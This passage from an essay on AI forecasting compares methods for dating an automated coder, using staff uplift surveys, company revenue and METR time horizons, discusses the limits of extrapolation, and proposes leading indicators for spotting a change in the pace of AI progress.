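The 1.2× is the top of the range from a METR study. METR thinks the study's estimates are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4× comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. If the more recent figure of 12× from Anthropic's staff counted as coding uplift, the wait would be only four months. The new method depends less on the shape of the curve and more on a present value that nobody has measured well.

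The growth rate comes partly from staff surveys too. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of deference to colleagues. But the 1.25× was the median answer among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4× was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the growth may come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were averaged.

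A third method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. This method can mislead if companies sell more of the same ability, or if customers pay with money from AI suppliers.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that date than it seems, because the same person guessed the values for all three and the methods share one underlying model. The forecasters admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his values. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland called it "somewhat concerning" that his dates and Kokotajlo's had stayed about as far apart as before. He has said that, apart from the model's parameters, they probably differ most in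 their intuitions about where progress in coding agents leads.

### Which level of the trend matters?

Even a steady trend can't date a milestone until the forecaster chooses what level counts as reaching it. Two forecasters on the original *AI 2027* model chose very different 80% horizons for a superhuman coder: 1.5 months and 10 years. The gap between them is 6.3 doublings, which would take 25 months at a constant four months each. If doublings keep getting shorter, the choice matters much less, because the last ones take almost no time. Forecasters who expect this can therefore agree on a date even if they disagree about the horizon required.

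*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives as its main objection to dating smarter-than-human AI from a graph that the graph doesn't show what a model will be able to do. A trend in perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, is easy to extend, but nobody could have worked out in advance how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess. People had to build the model and try it. Nor can anyone work out in advance the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

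This is a strong argument against precise dates for abilities that no AI has yet, but it is weaker when applied to milestones close to what researchers already measure. For example, forecasting when AI will finish most week-long coding tasks of the kind METR uses doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, similarly argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but badly underestimates progress on tasks it can't yet do. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do. It left out programming, mathematics, answering questions and generating images, which were all important by 2025. Forecasters also have almost no trend to extrapolate when scores on a benchmark are near zero.

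For such tasks Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation is enough if the learning algorithm is good. Developers already had enough compute to match a brain's lifetime of learning, so he asks how much more they would need to find the algorithm. He puts the upper limit at 10^45 operations, an estimate of the maximum useful computation evolution could have done. Developers had used perhaps 10^30. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in between, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 factors and gives a 20% chance of human-level AI. He halves this to 10% for doubts about the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

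The calculation replaces the choice of a benchmark score with an arbitrary assumption about how hard the search is. It may still be a useful check on someone who rules out a new ability because today's models score zero.

### What a time horizon leaves open

METR's January list gives more reasons why a horizon can't be converted directly into a milestone. One is that horizons depend heavily on the kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks done by looking at a computer screen and operating the computer than on software tasks. If that gap stays constant and horizons double every four months, computer use would lag software by about two years. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

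Some jobs are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% or 80% horizon is weak evidence of whether it can. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

Very long horizons may not have a clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take months involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager. We can't tell which from METR's data, because none of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person.

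Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work AI takes over, either. An AI that needs help half as often may need it with more complicated problems, which take people longer to fix. METR says that to convert a horizon into a research speed-up, it would need records of how long people spend instructing AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves.

It is also hard to set a milestone in terms of uplift. One reader of the August update objected that even a huge speed-up for programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. If a tool makes a programmer 32 times as fast but can't do anything on its own, a company still can't lay off its last programmer. Another commenter replied that AI will take over coding work gradually, so uplift is a reasonable guide to how much is left. That seems right until only a few tasks remain, but the company will still need people if AI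 can't do those tasks.

### Early signs of a new rate

The thresholds below are rough suggestions for spotting a change in the rate of progress. They mark a pace at least about 50% faster or slower than now, with a wider margin for the time horizon because of its measurement error.

| Measure over 12 months | Present pace | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of the 50% horizon on one task suite | 3 | 5 or more | 1 or fewer |
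| Rise in the best ECI score | 14 points | 21 or more | 7 or less |
| Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 4× or more | 1.6× or less |

A change in the rate should appear in chip sales first, because new chips take time to affect models. The spending forecasts for 2027 imply growth of 1.7 to 2.4 times, which is towards the slower end but doesn't quite reach it.

Progress on real work needs to be tested separately. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks in October 2026. If their 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, they should succeed at half of these tasks by about May 2027. Reaching 50% by early March would suggest that progress is about 50% faster than this forecast assumes, and still being below 50% at the end of 2027 would suggest that it is about half as fast. The test works only if the mix of tasks stays the same.

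Signs that AI is replacing research labour could appear before any change in scores. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far this has gone and how it affects progress and oversight. They consider three of them fairly easy for companies to track: the number of researchers, how the company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than staff. They also suggest outsiders could start estimating the first two from public sources.

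None of these measures is enough on its own. A rising capital share could mean that AI is doing more of the research, or just that chips have become more expensive. The clearest sign that AI is doing more would be a company whose staff stopped growing while its models kept improving at the same pace and its experimental compute grew no faster than before. AI would then most likely be doing the work that additional staff would have done.

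Writing forecasts down also helps, because a missed forecast can reveal a change in the rate within weeks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) looks back at predictions made in mid-January for the whole year. By early March, the forecast for the 50% time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too low. But METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, so after one surprise like this, a forecaster should check the next few models before adopting a new rate.
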